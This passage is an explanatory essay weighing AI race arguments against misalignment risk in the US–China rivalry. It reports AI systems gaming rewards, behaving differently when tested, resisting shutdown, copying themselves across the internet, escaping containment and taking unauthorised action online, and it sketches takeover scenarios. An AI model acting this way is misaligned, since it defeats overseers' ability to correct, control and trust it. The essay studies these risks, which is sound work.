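# Accepting misalignment risk to prevent authoritarian dominance of advanced AI

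## The dispute and its basic terms

The country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) must choose between taking more time to make its systems safe, which raises the chance that a rival overtakes it, and moving faster, which raises the chance that it builds a system nobody can control. The debate is mostly about the United States and China. One side holds that democracies must reach the most powerful forms of AI before an authoritarian government does, even if that leaves less time for safety work. The other side answers that an AI nobody can control would be a disaster whoever built it.

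Many people fear both misaligned AI and authoritarian dominance of advanced AI. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes his essay explaining the delay, in which he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and, in the next sentence, that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". People who accept both statements still have to decide how much of one risk to take in order to reduce the other, and most of the dispute is about that decision.

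Racing, in this dispute, means developing AI faster than safety alone would advise, in order to stay ahead of a rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count three dangers in it. The rival may win anyway, since at most one country can come first. The race may also start a war: nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies count missiles, so each side may misjudge its strength, or strike early for fear of falling behind for good. Both of those dangers are familiar from older arms races. The new one is that people lose control of the technology altogether, and haste makes this likelier because, as the three authors put it, AGI built without regard for safety is faster and easier to develop than AGI that is safe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent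 people.)

### Alignment, control and superintelligence

Alignment means that an AI system reliably pursues the goals its controllers intend. A system can end up pursuing other goals, and so be misaligned, without any programmer making an obvious mistake, because programmers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals line by line. They train it in large part by reinforcement learning, which rewards the system when its behaviour looks right. The reward only approximates what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Rendall and colleagues also point out that training reveals little about why a system behaves as it does, since many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour once the system is in use. The newest models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when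 they do, so good test results are weaker evidence of alignment than they appear.

None of this requires malice or consciousness. In the usual illustration, which Stephen Hawking gave, an engineer with nothing against ants floods an anthill because it lies where the reservoir has to go.

Alignment in this sense means obedience to whoever controls the AI. The controller's goals may be bad for everyone else, and an aligned AI can serve a dictator as faithfully as a parliament. The word is also used more loosely. KTVU, for instance, explains alignment as behaviour in accordance with human values and intent, but these conflict when the person giving the orders wants something terrible. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, not humanity's. They add that the problem is not limited to autocracies, since an American monopoly on very powerful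 AI could put a dictator in power in the United States.

Progress on alignment does not reduce the fear of a Chinese victory, and may well increase it, because a government can dominate others through AI only if the AI does what the government tells it. If an authoritarian state's most powerful system is misaligned, it endangers that state as well as everyone else.

Loss of control is the outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned AI, and at its most extreme it includes human extinction. It requires much more than misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that one of its research models had got onto the internet through a configuration error, but the company contained it and regained control. The worry is that nobody could contain a more capable system. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, so a capable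 misaligned AI would have reason to resist a shutdown. Rendall and colleagues suppose that it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people not to shut it down.

Systems of that kind would be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one. Both sides are most concerned that AI research could lead to one by becoming automated. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can help make better AI systems, which do the research better still. Researchers call such a feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Whether it would be fast is disputed, and sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, production and adoption. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* explains that the White House now says "super intelligence" where everyone else says AI. An official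 American statement about "super intelligence" may therefore refer only to today's software.

### Lead and decisive advantage

A country's lead is the number of months by which its best AI is ahead of another country's. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, judges that the United States currently has a lead, but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up.

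The lead matters to both camps because a country can use it in two ways. It can preserve the lead by putting every month into further capability, or it can use some of those months for safety work while the rival closes the gap. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made a well-known case for American speed in June 2024, used the second option to argue for the first. He argued that a country that is well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead on alignment when the dangerous moment comes. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, doubt that an American government would choose to do so. A lead may also be worth less than it seems, since a spy who steals a finished model can erase a year's advantage in an afternoon.

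A state has a decisive advantage if it can overpower all others, including nuclear powers, which takes more than being ahead in AI. To provide such an advantage, AI would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by creating a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to get round them. If he is right, those racing to build advanced AI have much less to gain from winning than they suppose.

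How much a lead of a few months matters also depends on how suddenly AI improves. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a Biden-era essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich, but every developed country ended up with them and the balance of power stayed roughly the same. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. According to the essay, AI would be like nuclear weapons only if it improved itself past some threshold almost overnight. Its makers would then have no chance to find and fix its faults at one level before it reached the next. Winning would therefore matter most when alignment is hardest, and people who dismiss sudden leaps as science fiction have little reason to talk of a race.

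This is a good argument against anyone who dismisses alignment and still insists on winning, but it is weaker against Aschenbrenner. He imagined an AI that improves over many months, fast enough for a lead to matter and perhaps slow enough for engineers to stop and test. The essay barely covers that case.

### Four outcomes

Put together, the terms give four places where the world could end up.

| Outcome | Whom the AI obeys | What could follow |
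|---|---|---|
| A democracy controls superintelligence | An elected government, or companies that answer to it | No foreign domination of that country; its own rulers may still abuse the power |
| An authoritarian state controls superintelligence | A ruler or ruling party | Authoritarian dominance, if the advantage is decisive |
| Nobody controls superintelligence | Nobody | Loss of control, up to human extinction, whoever built the system |
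| Nobody has built superintelligence yet | Does not apply | More time for safety work; the rivalry goes on |

China hawks, whose first priority is keeping China behind in AI, most fear authoritarian dominance, in which an authoritarian state gains a decisive advantage from AI that obeys it. They consider this worse than an ordinary defeat because it could lead to lock-in, a political order that AI makes practically impossible to reverse. Past tyrannies depended on soldiers, policemen and clerks who could refuse orders, and a regime with obedient machines would need far fewer of them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made a more everyday version of the hawkish case in November 2026, arguing that American laboratories must preserve their advantage to counter dangerous uses of AI from China.

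AI safety advocates most want to prevent humans from losing control of AI. They think the developer's nationality no longer matters once nobody can control the system. The labels "hawk" and "safety advocate" describe priorities, and the two groups' views overlap. Some hawks take misalignment seriously, as Aschenbrenner did, and some safety advocates favour keeping China behind.

They differ most visibly over the last row. Safety advocates think a world without superintelligence is best until somebody knows how to align one, and that a mutual slowdown, in which rival states agree to slow or halt frontier AI together, would make that world last longer. Hawks tend to think China would use the time to catch up. Others object because they want the benefits of superintelligence. Amodei calls a halt infeasible, and also undesirable, partly because it would delay those benefits. UA.News' *OpenAI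 and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that on the day of his essay, the heads of OpenAI proposed a position in between, with flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would let the technology arrive but hold it near a level that people might still be able to supervise.

### The choice in late 2026

The question became much more pressing during 2026. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), though Amodei says that they cannot yet create a new generation without people. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following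 rogue agent hacks* that both companies halted some training after AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, took unauthorised action on the internet. OpenAI paused again in September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Washington and Beijing have also begun to talk. They agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, and in November that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. TechRadar observed, however, that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance.

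Whether a leading state should wait or press on with advanced AI depends on four quantities. The most discussed is the chance of losing control of the AI if it presses on, which nobody knows. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that it is hard to be very confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

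How much extra time reduces misalignment risk gets less attention and probably deserves more. If alignment turns out to be easy, a delay has little risk to remove. If it is so hard that another year of research would change nothing, only a much longer halt would help. A short delay is worthwhile when the difficulty falls between these extremes. Evidence on this is thin. UNN reported that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems during its delay, but it is difficult to estimate how much this reduced the risk.

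The chance that the delay lets a rival reach advanced AI first depends on the size of the lead, how well the leader guards its models against theft, and whether the rival is trying to reach advanced AI at all. The final question is how bad a rival getting there first would be compared with losing control of the AI. That comparison has to include the possibility that the rival loses control too.

A small sum shows how the four fit together. Set the harm of losing control at 1, and assume for simplicity that a state which presses on is certain to come first. Let *p* be its chance of losing control if it presses on, *p′* the lower chance after a delay, *q* the chance that the delay lets a rival in first, and *b* the harm of the rival's arrival. Waiting is better when

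*p* > (1 − *q*) × *p′* + *q* × *b*.

In an invented example, pressing on carries a 20% chance of losing control, and a delay would cut it to 12%. The rival would have a 20% chance of losing control of its own system. If the system obeyed, the rival's rule would be half as bad as losing control, so *b* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the delay gives the rival a 10% chance of coming first, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.168, which is less than 0.20, so the state should wait. If the delay gives the rival a 20% chance of coming first, the right-hand side is 0.216, and the state should press on.

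Values can change the result as easily as facts can. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" amounts to setting *b* at 1, which makes even a 10% chance of being overtaken too high to justify waiting (the right-hand side is 0.208). The Astral Codex Ten essay takes nearly the opposite view. It supposes that an aligned superintelligence would create so much wealth that any ruler who wasn't a sadist could let people live well, and that it isn't worth risking survival to change who governs. On that view, only the rival's own risk of losing control counts, so *b* falls to 0.2 and waiting is better even when the rival has a 20% chance of coming first.

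The four quantities can change, although the sum treats them as fixed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence today and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start, which would raise *q* and leave both countries with less time for safety. A mutual slowdown would lower *q*, because if China verifiably stops too, the United States can spend a year on alignment and still keep its lead.

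## The case for racing

People who argue for racing mostly do not expect China to stop, verifiably or otherwise. Their texts contain four separate arguments, which are easy to run together because they share premises. The premises are these:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence within years, because no agreement to hold back would last.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage.
3. China can come first if the United States slows down.
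4. Authoritarian dominance would be a catastrophe, and perhaps a permanent one.
5. The leader can align its system in the time it has.
6. The leader builds more carefully than its rivals would.
7. A leader with months to spare will spend some of them on safety.
8. A leader can make other states accept safety rules.

| Argument | Premises it needs | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance: the first to superintelligence dominates, so a democracy must be first | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Speed, until no rival can overtake |
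| Time: a lead buys time for alignment | 1, 3, 7, and that extra months make alignment likelier | A wide lead, however the leader gets it |
| Careless rival: if we hold back, someone less careful builds it anyway | 1, 3, 6 | Staying just ahead, and going no faster than that takes |
| Leverage: a lead lets the leader impose safety rules | 5, 8, and a weaker form of 2 | A wide lead that rivals can see |

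Three of the four arguments fail if the rivals can agree to slow down together, so the case for racing depends heavily on the claim that they can't. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, calls the hope of a safety treaty fanciful and draws his reasons from nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. A treaty that left both sides with none would be fragile, because even a small secret programme could then let one side overwhelm the other. He thinks AI resembles the second case, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, the temptation to race ahead in secret is too strong.

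That reasoning assumes that months would be decisive and that inspectors would miss the breakout. Aschenbrenner himself expects the largest computing clusters to draw 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of American electricity output, and clusters that size would be hard to hide. A state might still cheat by secretly returning existing data centres to the forbidden work.

### Dominance

Aschenbrenner argues for coming first because he expects automated AI research to lead to rapid military advances. In the summary on his website, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicts that hundreds of millions of AI systems doing research will compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The resulting superintelligences would then make a century of advances in military technology in under ten years.

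Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was twenty or thirty years ahead, and the ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

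Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so the comparison leaves out the hardest part, which is overcoming a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner addresses this with the kind of schemes that James Fearon doubts, including thousands of interceptors for each warhead and mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles. He calls success likely, but he mostly describes the inventions instead of arguing that they would work, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science.

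Aschenbrenner wants a democracy to win because he wants competition and the correction of errors to continue. He thinks these matter because nobody knows which values are right, and that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot police could end them for good. He does not rest the case on democratic values being better, and he says he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. He also thinks the head of a private AI company could use superintelligence to stage a coup against the American government, which is one reason he wants the government in charge.

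The argument also depends on the winner's AI obeying the winner. Aschenbrenner believes that alignment is solvable, and that engineers can align somewhat superhuman systems and then use those systems to align their successors. He admits in a footnote that, given the stakes, "muddling through" is in some sense a terrible plan.

Official arguments for racing in Washington show much less concern about misalignment. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It called for multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies and top priority in defence supply, but set no conditions on alignment. Aschenbrenner had predicted such a government project five months earlier, but he wanted it partly because he doubted that start-ups would ever delay a dangerous training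 run.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration sought American leadership through faster innovation, more data centres and exports of American AI. It also recommended research into how models work internally and how to control them, largely because armed forces can't rely on systems nobody understands, but it did not consider the possibility that racing makes a loss of control more likely.

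### Time for alignment

A state that wants to delay for safety work and stay ahead needs a lead longer than the delay. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large part of its computing power from capability to alignment. It could do so with a two-year lead, but a two-month lead would leave no margin, and he expects it would then race "no holds barred" towards systems it did not understand.

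Dario Amodei made much the same case to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He thinks the danger arises when rivals are evenly matched at every stage. Each then has good reason to keep pushing, because the technology has so much economic and military value, and neither wants safety laws that bind only itself. Opponents of AI legislation in the United States say that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, an argument Amodei called "absolutely correct". A country in this position has to worry both that its rival's AI is unsafe and that the rival will dominate it, and it has no spare time to deal with either. He thinks a lead would be better. In his example, the United States is two years ahead and spends six months of that lead making its own systems safe.

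Neither man pays enough attention to how the effect of a delay depends on the size of the American lead. A six-month delay would leave the United States 18 months ahead if it started with a two-year lead, but four months behind if it started with a two-month lead. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) put the lead at "at least several months", stressed that such estimates are uncertain, and argued that better enforcement and tighter controls could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. On the paper's estimate of the current lead, a six-month delay might use up all of it.

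Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can widen its lead either by accelerating or by holding its adversary back. He expected some acceleration to be necessary but preferred export controls on advanced chips, because going faster reduces the time for care that the lead is supposed to provide. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand, securing the laboratories against spies, also preserves a lead without speeding up development. Someone persuaded only by the argument that a lead provides time for care could therefore support strict export controls and heavy security while opposing any acceleration of American development.

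The controls also have to preserve the lead until there is a reason to use it. Amodei placed the critical period between 2026 and 2030 at the latest, and granted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over ten to fifteen years. If superintelligence takes that long, the lead may be gone by then.

I would expect most doubts to settle on whether anyone would spend it at all.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety, and that Western laboratories would have to coordinate, since a company that stops alone may lose its place to another American one. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November 2026 is evidence that a leading developer will now give up some time, but one company's pause does not slow the country. Amodei proposes legislation, which can bind every Western company at once. He thinks fear of China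 is the obstacle to such laws and hopes a wide lead would remove that fear, but politicians may well keep citing China however wide the lead is.

Anthropic's good scenario for 2028 does little to settle whether a lead would be used for safety work. In it, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", so nobody is using up the lead by slowing down. The company says a lead would give democracies time to set rules and norms, and warns that a close race would push developers to skip safety measures before release. But it does not set aside a specific number of months for safety work, and it does not discuss misalignment by name.

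### The careless rival

The argument that someone less careful will build superintelligence anyway doesn't depend on any view about dictatorship, and it applies equally to two companies in the same city. Aschenbrenner quotes a version from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asked whether stopping would only mean that someone "with less scruples" built superintelligence first. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and critic of racing, says people who want to race to superintelligence safely usually reason that it is inevitable, so their own side had better build it.

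Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers take less care. By 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. The gap is large, but the test measured misuse, in which a model does what a malicious user asks. The result is little evidence about which country would lose control of a superintelligence.

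Even a more careful developer has to consider how rushing affects the safety of its own work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 10% chance of losing control if it comes first without racing, that its rival has a 25% chance, and that each is equally likely to come first. The overall risk is 17.5%. Now suppose that racing raises the careful developer's chance of coming first to 80% but doubles its own risk to 20%. The overall risk rises to 21%. In this example, racing reduces the overall risk only if the developer's own risk stays below about 16% and the rival doesn't speed up in response. The rival may also think it is the more careful one, so a Chinese laboratory that distrusts OpenAI can make the same argument for racing.

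### Leverage and the entente

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race to superintelligence and then bargain with its rivals. Once its victory is clear, it would promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other countries, and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

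Amodei proposed something similar, which he called an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good that AI could do. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority to put pressure on them while offering a share in the benefits of AI to more and more countries, until its worst adversaries found it better to stop competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. The plan therefore calls for speed and a wide lead, though in the ChinaTalk interview he was warier of speed.

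Anthropic makes a milder claim in the 2028 paper, that talks with China about safety go best when the United States has a large advantage. The company also expects the contest to continue without a finish line, and to depend on adoption at home and sales abroad as well as model quality. If that is right, the first state to build superintelligence may not dominate any others, but it could still have something they want enough to bargain for.

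Aschenbrenner and Amodei both take nuclear diplomacy as their precedent, and Aschenbrenner calls it the only path that anyone has shown to work. But the history fits his plan poorly, because his plan has the winner set terms for its main competitor. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 produced no nonproliferation regime. By the time the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries, including China, had tested the bomb. The United States negotiated the text with the Soviet Union, and the two armed rivals agreed to restrain third parties.

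The plan also faces the risk of an early strike. Aschenbrenner himself expects each side to have strong incentives to disable the other's data centres before the other's superintelligence can produce, say, an impenetrable missile defence. His offer to China would have to come late enough for Beijing to know it could not win, but before Beijing decided on sabotage. That interval may be short, and a wider lead would not obviously lengthen it.

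### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, attacked the entente the same month Amodei proposed it. He thinks developers will probably build AGI before anyone learns to control it. They spend far more on capability than on alignment, and most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, which may leave their goals unchanged. He argues that an American race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would cut corners. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes.

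Other critics focus on China's response. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in *Current Affairs*, faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one nation's defensive measures look like aggression to another and set off an arms race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's talk of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. This objection applies most strongly to the call for speed, but export controls can also look hostile.

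Tegmark also remarks that tobacco and oil companies found creative arguments against regulation, and then sets motive aside. Amodei runs a company that sells AI models, and the measures in its 2028 paper would hold back Chinese competitors, stop them from training on the outputs of American models and promote American AI abroad. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described Aschenbrenner as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. He launched the fund alongside the essay after OpenAI fired him, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Nvidia, which makes the chips, also has a financial interest when it argues that export controls send customers to its Chinese competitor Huawei. These interests are a reason to check both sides' factual claims against other sources, but they don't affect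 whether a two-month lead leaves time for safety work.

Tegmark wants countries to press ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable AI built for specific purposes, instead of the entente. Each government would set safety standards out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and governments could harmonise them later. AGI would stay off the market until its maker could give a quantitative safety guarantee. His benchmark is the jet engine, which must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. The most dangerous work would also need approval before development, so the standards would effectively halt AGI for now.

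The plan needs no treaty at the start, but it works only if Beijing also concludes that AGI is too dangerous to build. If Beijing doesn't, American standards restrain only Americans, which is the outcome Amodei fears. Aschenbrenner would say that even shared alarm isn't enough, because governments that understand the danger of superintelligence will also understand the value of building it first.

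Amodei's remarks to ChinaTalk a few months later partly answer this, though he was addressing advocates of a pause in general. He said that the arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe worried him but were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers stop. He thought treaties might make things 10% safer, and he wanted to pursue that improvement. Truly compelling evidence of danger could change the situation, he said, and people who want a pause should make finding it their first task. Tegmark would put the burden of evidence on developers, who under his plan may not build AGI until they can show that they can control it.

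## Whether a state can win with a misaligned AI

The dominance argument for racing depends on the winner's AI obeying the winner. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject this assumption in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, including the people who made it, so a country that came first would win nothing. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI soon would be "a death sentence" if developers used anything like modern methods and understood AI no better than they do now. This warning would not apply to a country that had found a reliable way to align superintelligence, but he and Yudkowsky think nobody is close to finding one.

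### Why the builder's nationality might not matter

Soares says that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them, and have very little ability to make those systems care about anything in particular. If developers can't choose a system's goals, a democratic government can't give it democratic ones. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". Someone can accept this argument and still think the Chinese government is far worse than the American one.

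The higher the risk of losing control of superintelligence, the less it matters which country builds it first. Suppose that someone will build it, and that whoever does has a probability *p* of losing control of it. Count losing control as a harm of 1 and domination by a rival as a harm of *d*. If the rival comes first, the expected harm is *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*. If one's own country comes first, it is *p*. Winning is therefore worth the difference, (1 − *p*) × *d*. With *d* at 0.5, winning is worth 0.45 when the risk is 10%, but only 0.025 when the risk is 95%. At 95%, which country builds the system still matters, but very little compared with whether anyone builds it.

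Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that much depends on the odds. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page of the supplement, they grant that some state might be reckless enough to go ahead if its leaders believed that AI had a 95% chance of bringing its creator wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think such leaders would have the odds badly wrong, and that leaders who understood the danger would avoid building superintelligence just as they would avoid starting a nuclear war. The argument can therefore persuade only a government that already accepts something close to their estimate. Warnings of this kind can also attract people to the technology. *Book Review*, a discussion of the book on the forum LessWrong, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier efforts to prevent disaster helped fund DeepMind and inspire OpenAI.

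The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, addressed a similar argument to people who do want to win. Its *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) compares misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. A government might order such a system to hack an enemy's servers, and the system might hack the government's servers instead because that was the easiest way to take control of its reward. The group concludes that it wouldn't matter if China got to misaligned AI first.

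That conclusion is wrong if the AI is a superintelligence. A missile that explodes on its pad mostly hurts the country that built it, and a rival might be pleased, but an uncontrolled superintelligence in China would endanger Americans as much as one in California. Rendall and colleagues infer that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control, so each has a selfish reason to share what it learns about alignment. They cite the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment techniques would have an added drawback, though, because an obedient AI would also make it easier for China to dominate other countries.

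### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is self-defeating, and their argument does not rely on any estimate of how hard alignment is. They grant two assumptions that the case for an American race needs: that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to the first state that builds it, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They conclude that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

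They start from the fact that military advantage is relative. If AI improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level, or see what was coming and interfere before the leader finished. To give one state a decisive advantage, a new system would have to defeat both nuclear deterrence and the best AI that any plausible coalition of rivals had by then. Only extremely fast growth in capability is likely to put one state that far ahead.

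Fast growth in AI capability makes loss of control more likely, because a method that controls one system may fail on a system many times more capable, and engineers would have very little time to develop another. A race makes this worse by drawing people and computing power away from research on control. Fast growth also makes loss of control more harmful, because a system that can overwhelm the armed forces of every great power can overwhelm those of the country that made it.

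Anyone who believes in a decisive advantage will find the point about harm hard to reject, but the point about likelihood is weaker. Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate the chance of losing control, and argue only that it is much higher if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage than if it doesn't. Yet their summary calls the probability "high", which doesn't follow, because a risk that rises tenfold from 1% is still only 10%. They also allow, in a footnote, that a leader might pull away through steady progress, although they think rivals would probably notice and steal the technology or attack. Aschenbrenner's forecast of rapid improvement over many months falls somewhere between steady progress and a sudden jump.

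The racing state would also have to finish its project without provoking a war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack American data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping the fighting would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, but its power consumption, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

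If Chinese spies can steal the model, the American lead disappears, but if they can't, Beijing has more reason to consider an attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Political leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, though clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change that. They also describe how war could start by mistake if one side had secretly crippled the other's forces with a cyberattack, because both might then enter a crisis expecting to win. Governments' disbelief in superintelligence makes a deliberate attack less likely, but it would also lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

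### Power inside the winning state

Katzke and Futerman think American democracy might not survive even if the United States avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence. A system that gives a state a decisive advantage over foreign armies also gives the few people who control it power over everyone else in the country. Those people might be company managers, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of those in control.

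Katzke and Futerman want superintelligence to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers may refuse illegal orders. Alignment alone would not provide this, because somebody would still have to decide which principles the system should follow and who should interpret them. That is work for lawyers, philosophers and legislatures as well as engineers. A race would leave them little time, and the project's secrecy would keep most of them out.

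Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could effectively limit so much power. If none could, they write, the best available outcome might be "enlightened despotism". They may be too pessimistic. The United States would begin with courts, elections and competing agencies, and Congress could divide control of the system among several bodies before it was switched on. But even a modest chance of tyranny at home reduces the value of winning. If an American victory had a 40% chance of producing a government as bad as foreign domination, it would be worth 40% less.

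People who want to win the race therefore need to explain what the winner would do next. The essay *Winning Arms Races* asks them to state their plan and explain why governments would carry it out instead of settling for something easier. It argues that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same thing once it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. The original reason for building the bomb had gone, but the United States built it anyway and gave other countries a reason to want one.

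### What alignment leaves unsolved

Two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had earlier argued that racing is a bad choice even for the likely winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Alignment would directly remove only one of the five.

| Danger | How it could happen | What could reduce it |
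|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | A system seeks power in order to pursue goals nobody gave it | Alignment research |
| Misuse of aligned AI | A person or group uses an obedient system to seize power | Keeping such systems away from dangerous people |
| Preventive war | A state attacks to stop a rival from finishing | Political agreement between the rivals |
| Accumulated disruption | Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society can't recover | More resilient institutions |
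| Gradual handover | Competition leads people to give more and more decisions to systems that each do as they are told | Coordination to limit competitive pressure |

Most of the other remedies depend on legislation, diplomacy or changes in institutions, which better AI can speed up only to a limited extent. The dangers can also return after the first AGI, so a country that wins has to keep control of every later system too. Even if the first AGI is aligned, its successor might not be, and Rendall and colleagues add that an aligned system may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

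Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing weakens the safety research the winner would rely on. They use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an actor's safety range is the highest level of capability it can handle safely and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. When tests show that the frontier is about to pass the safety range, the actor has to stop until its safety methods catch up. If competition prevents it from stopping, even accurate tests have little value.

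Faster development also reduces how much researchers can learn. If development goes twice as fast, researchers who need to study one generation of AI before anyone builds a more capable one have half as long to do so. Some of them can use AI to work faster, but a racing country has strong reasons to use those same systems for capabilities work instead.

The two authors doubt that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others in any case. A country might need a large lead, such as being at level 30 on some scale of capability while its rivals are at level 15, and being at level 30 against 29 might give it little. Rivals could prevent such a large lead through theft or sabotage. An intelligence explosion might open the gap too quickly for them to respond, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would have the advantage. Together with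 Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, this makes racing hard to defend. If AI improves slowly, rivals keep up, and if it improves very fast, the leader may lose control. Racing could work only at some speed in between, though nobody has shown that no such speed exists.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival will race whatever happens. They think this situation is unrealistic, because a rival is more likely to race if it sees the other side racing.

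### Lower risk and smaller advantages

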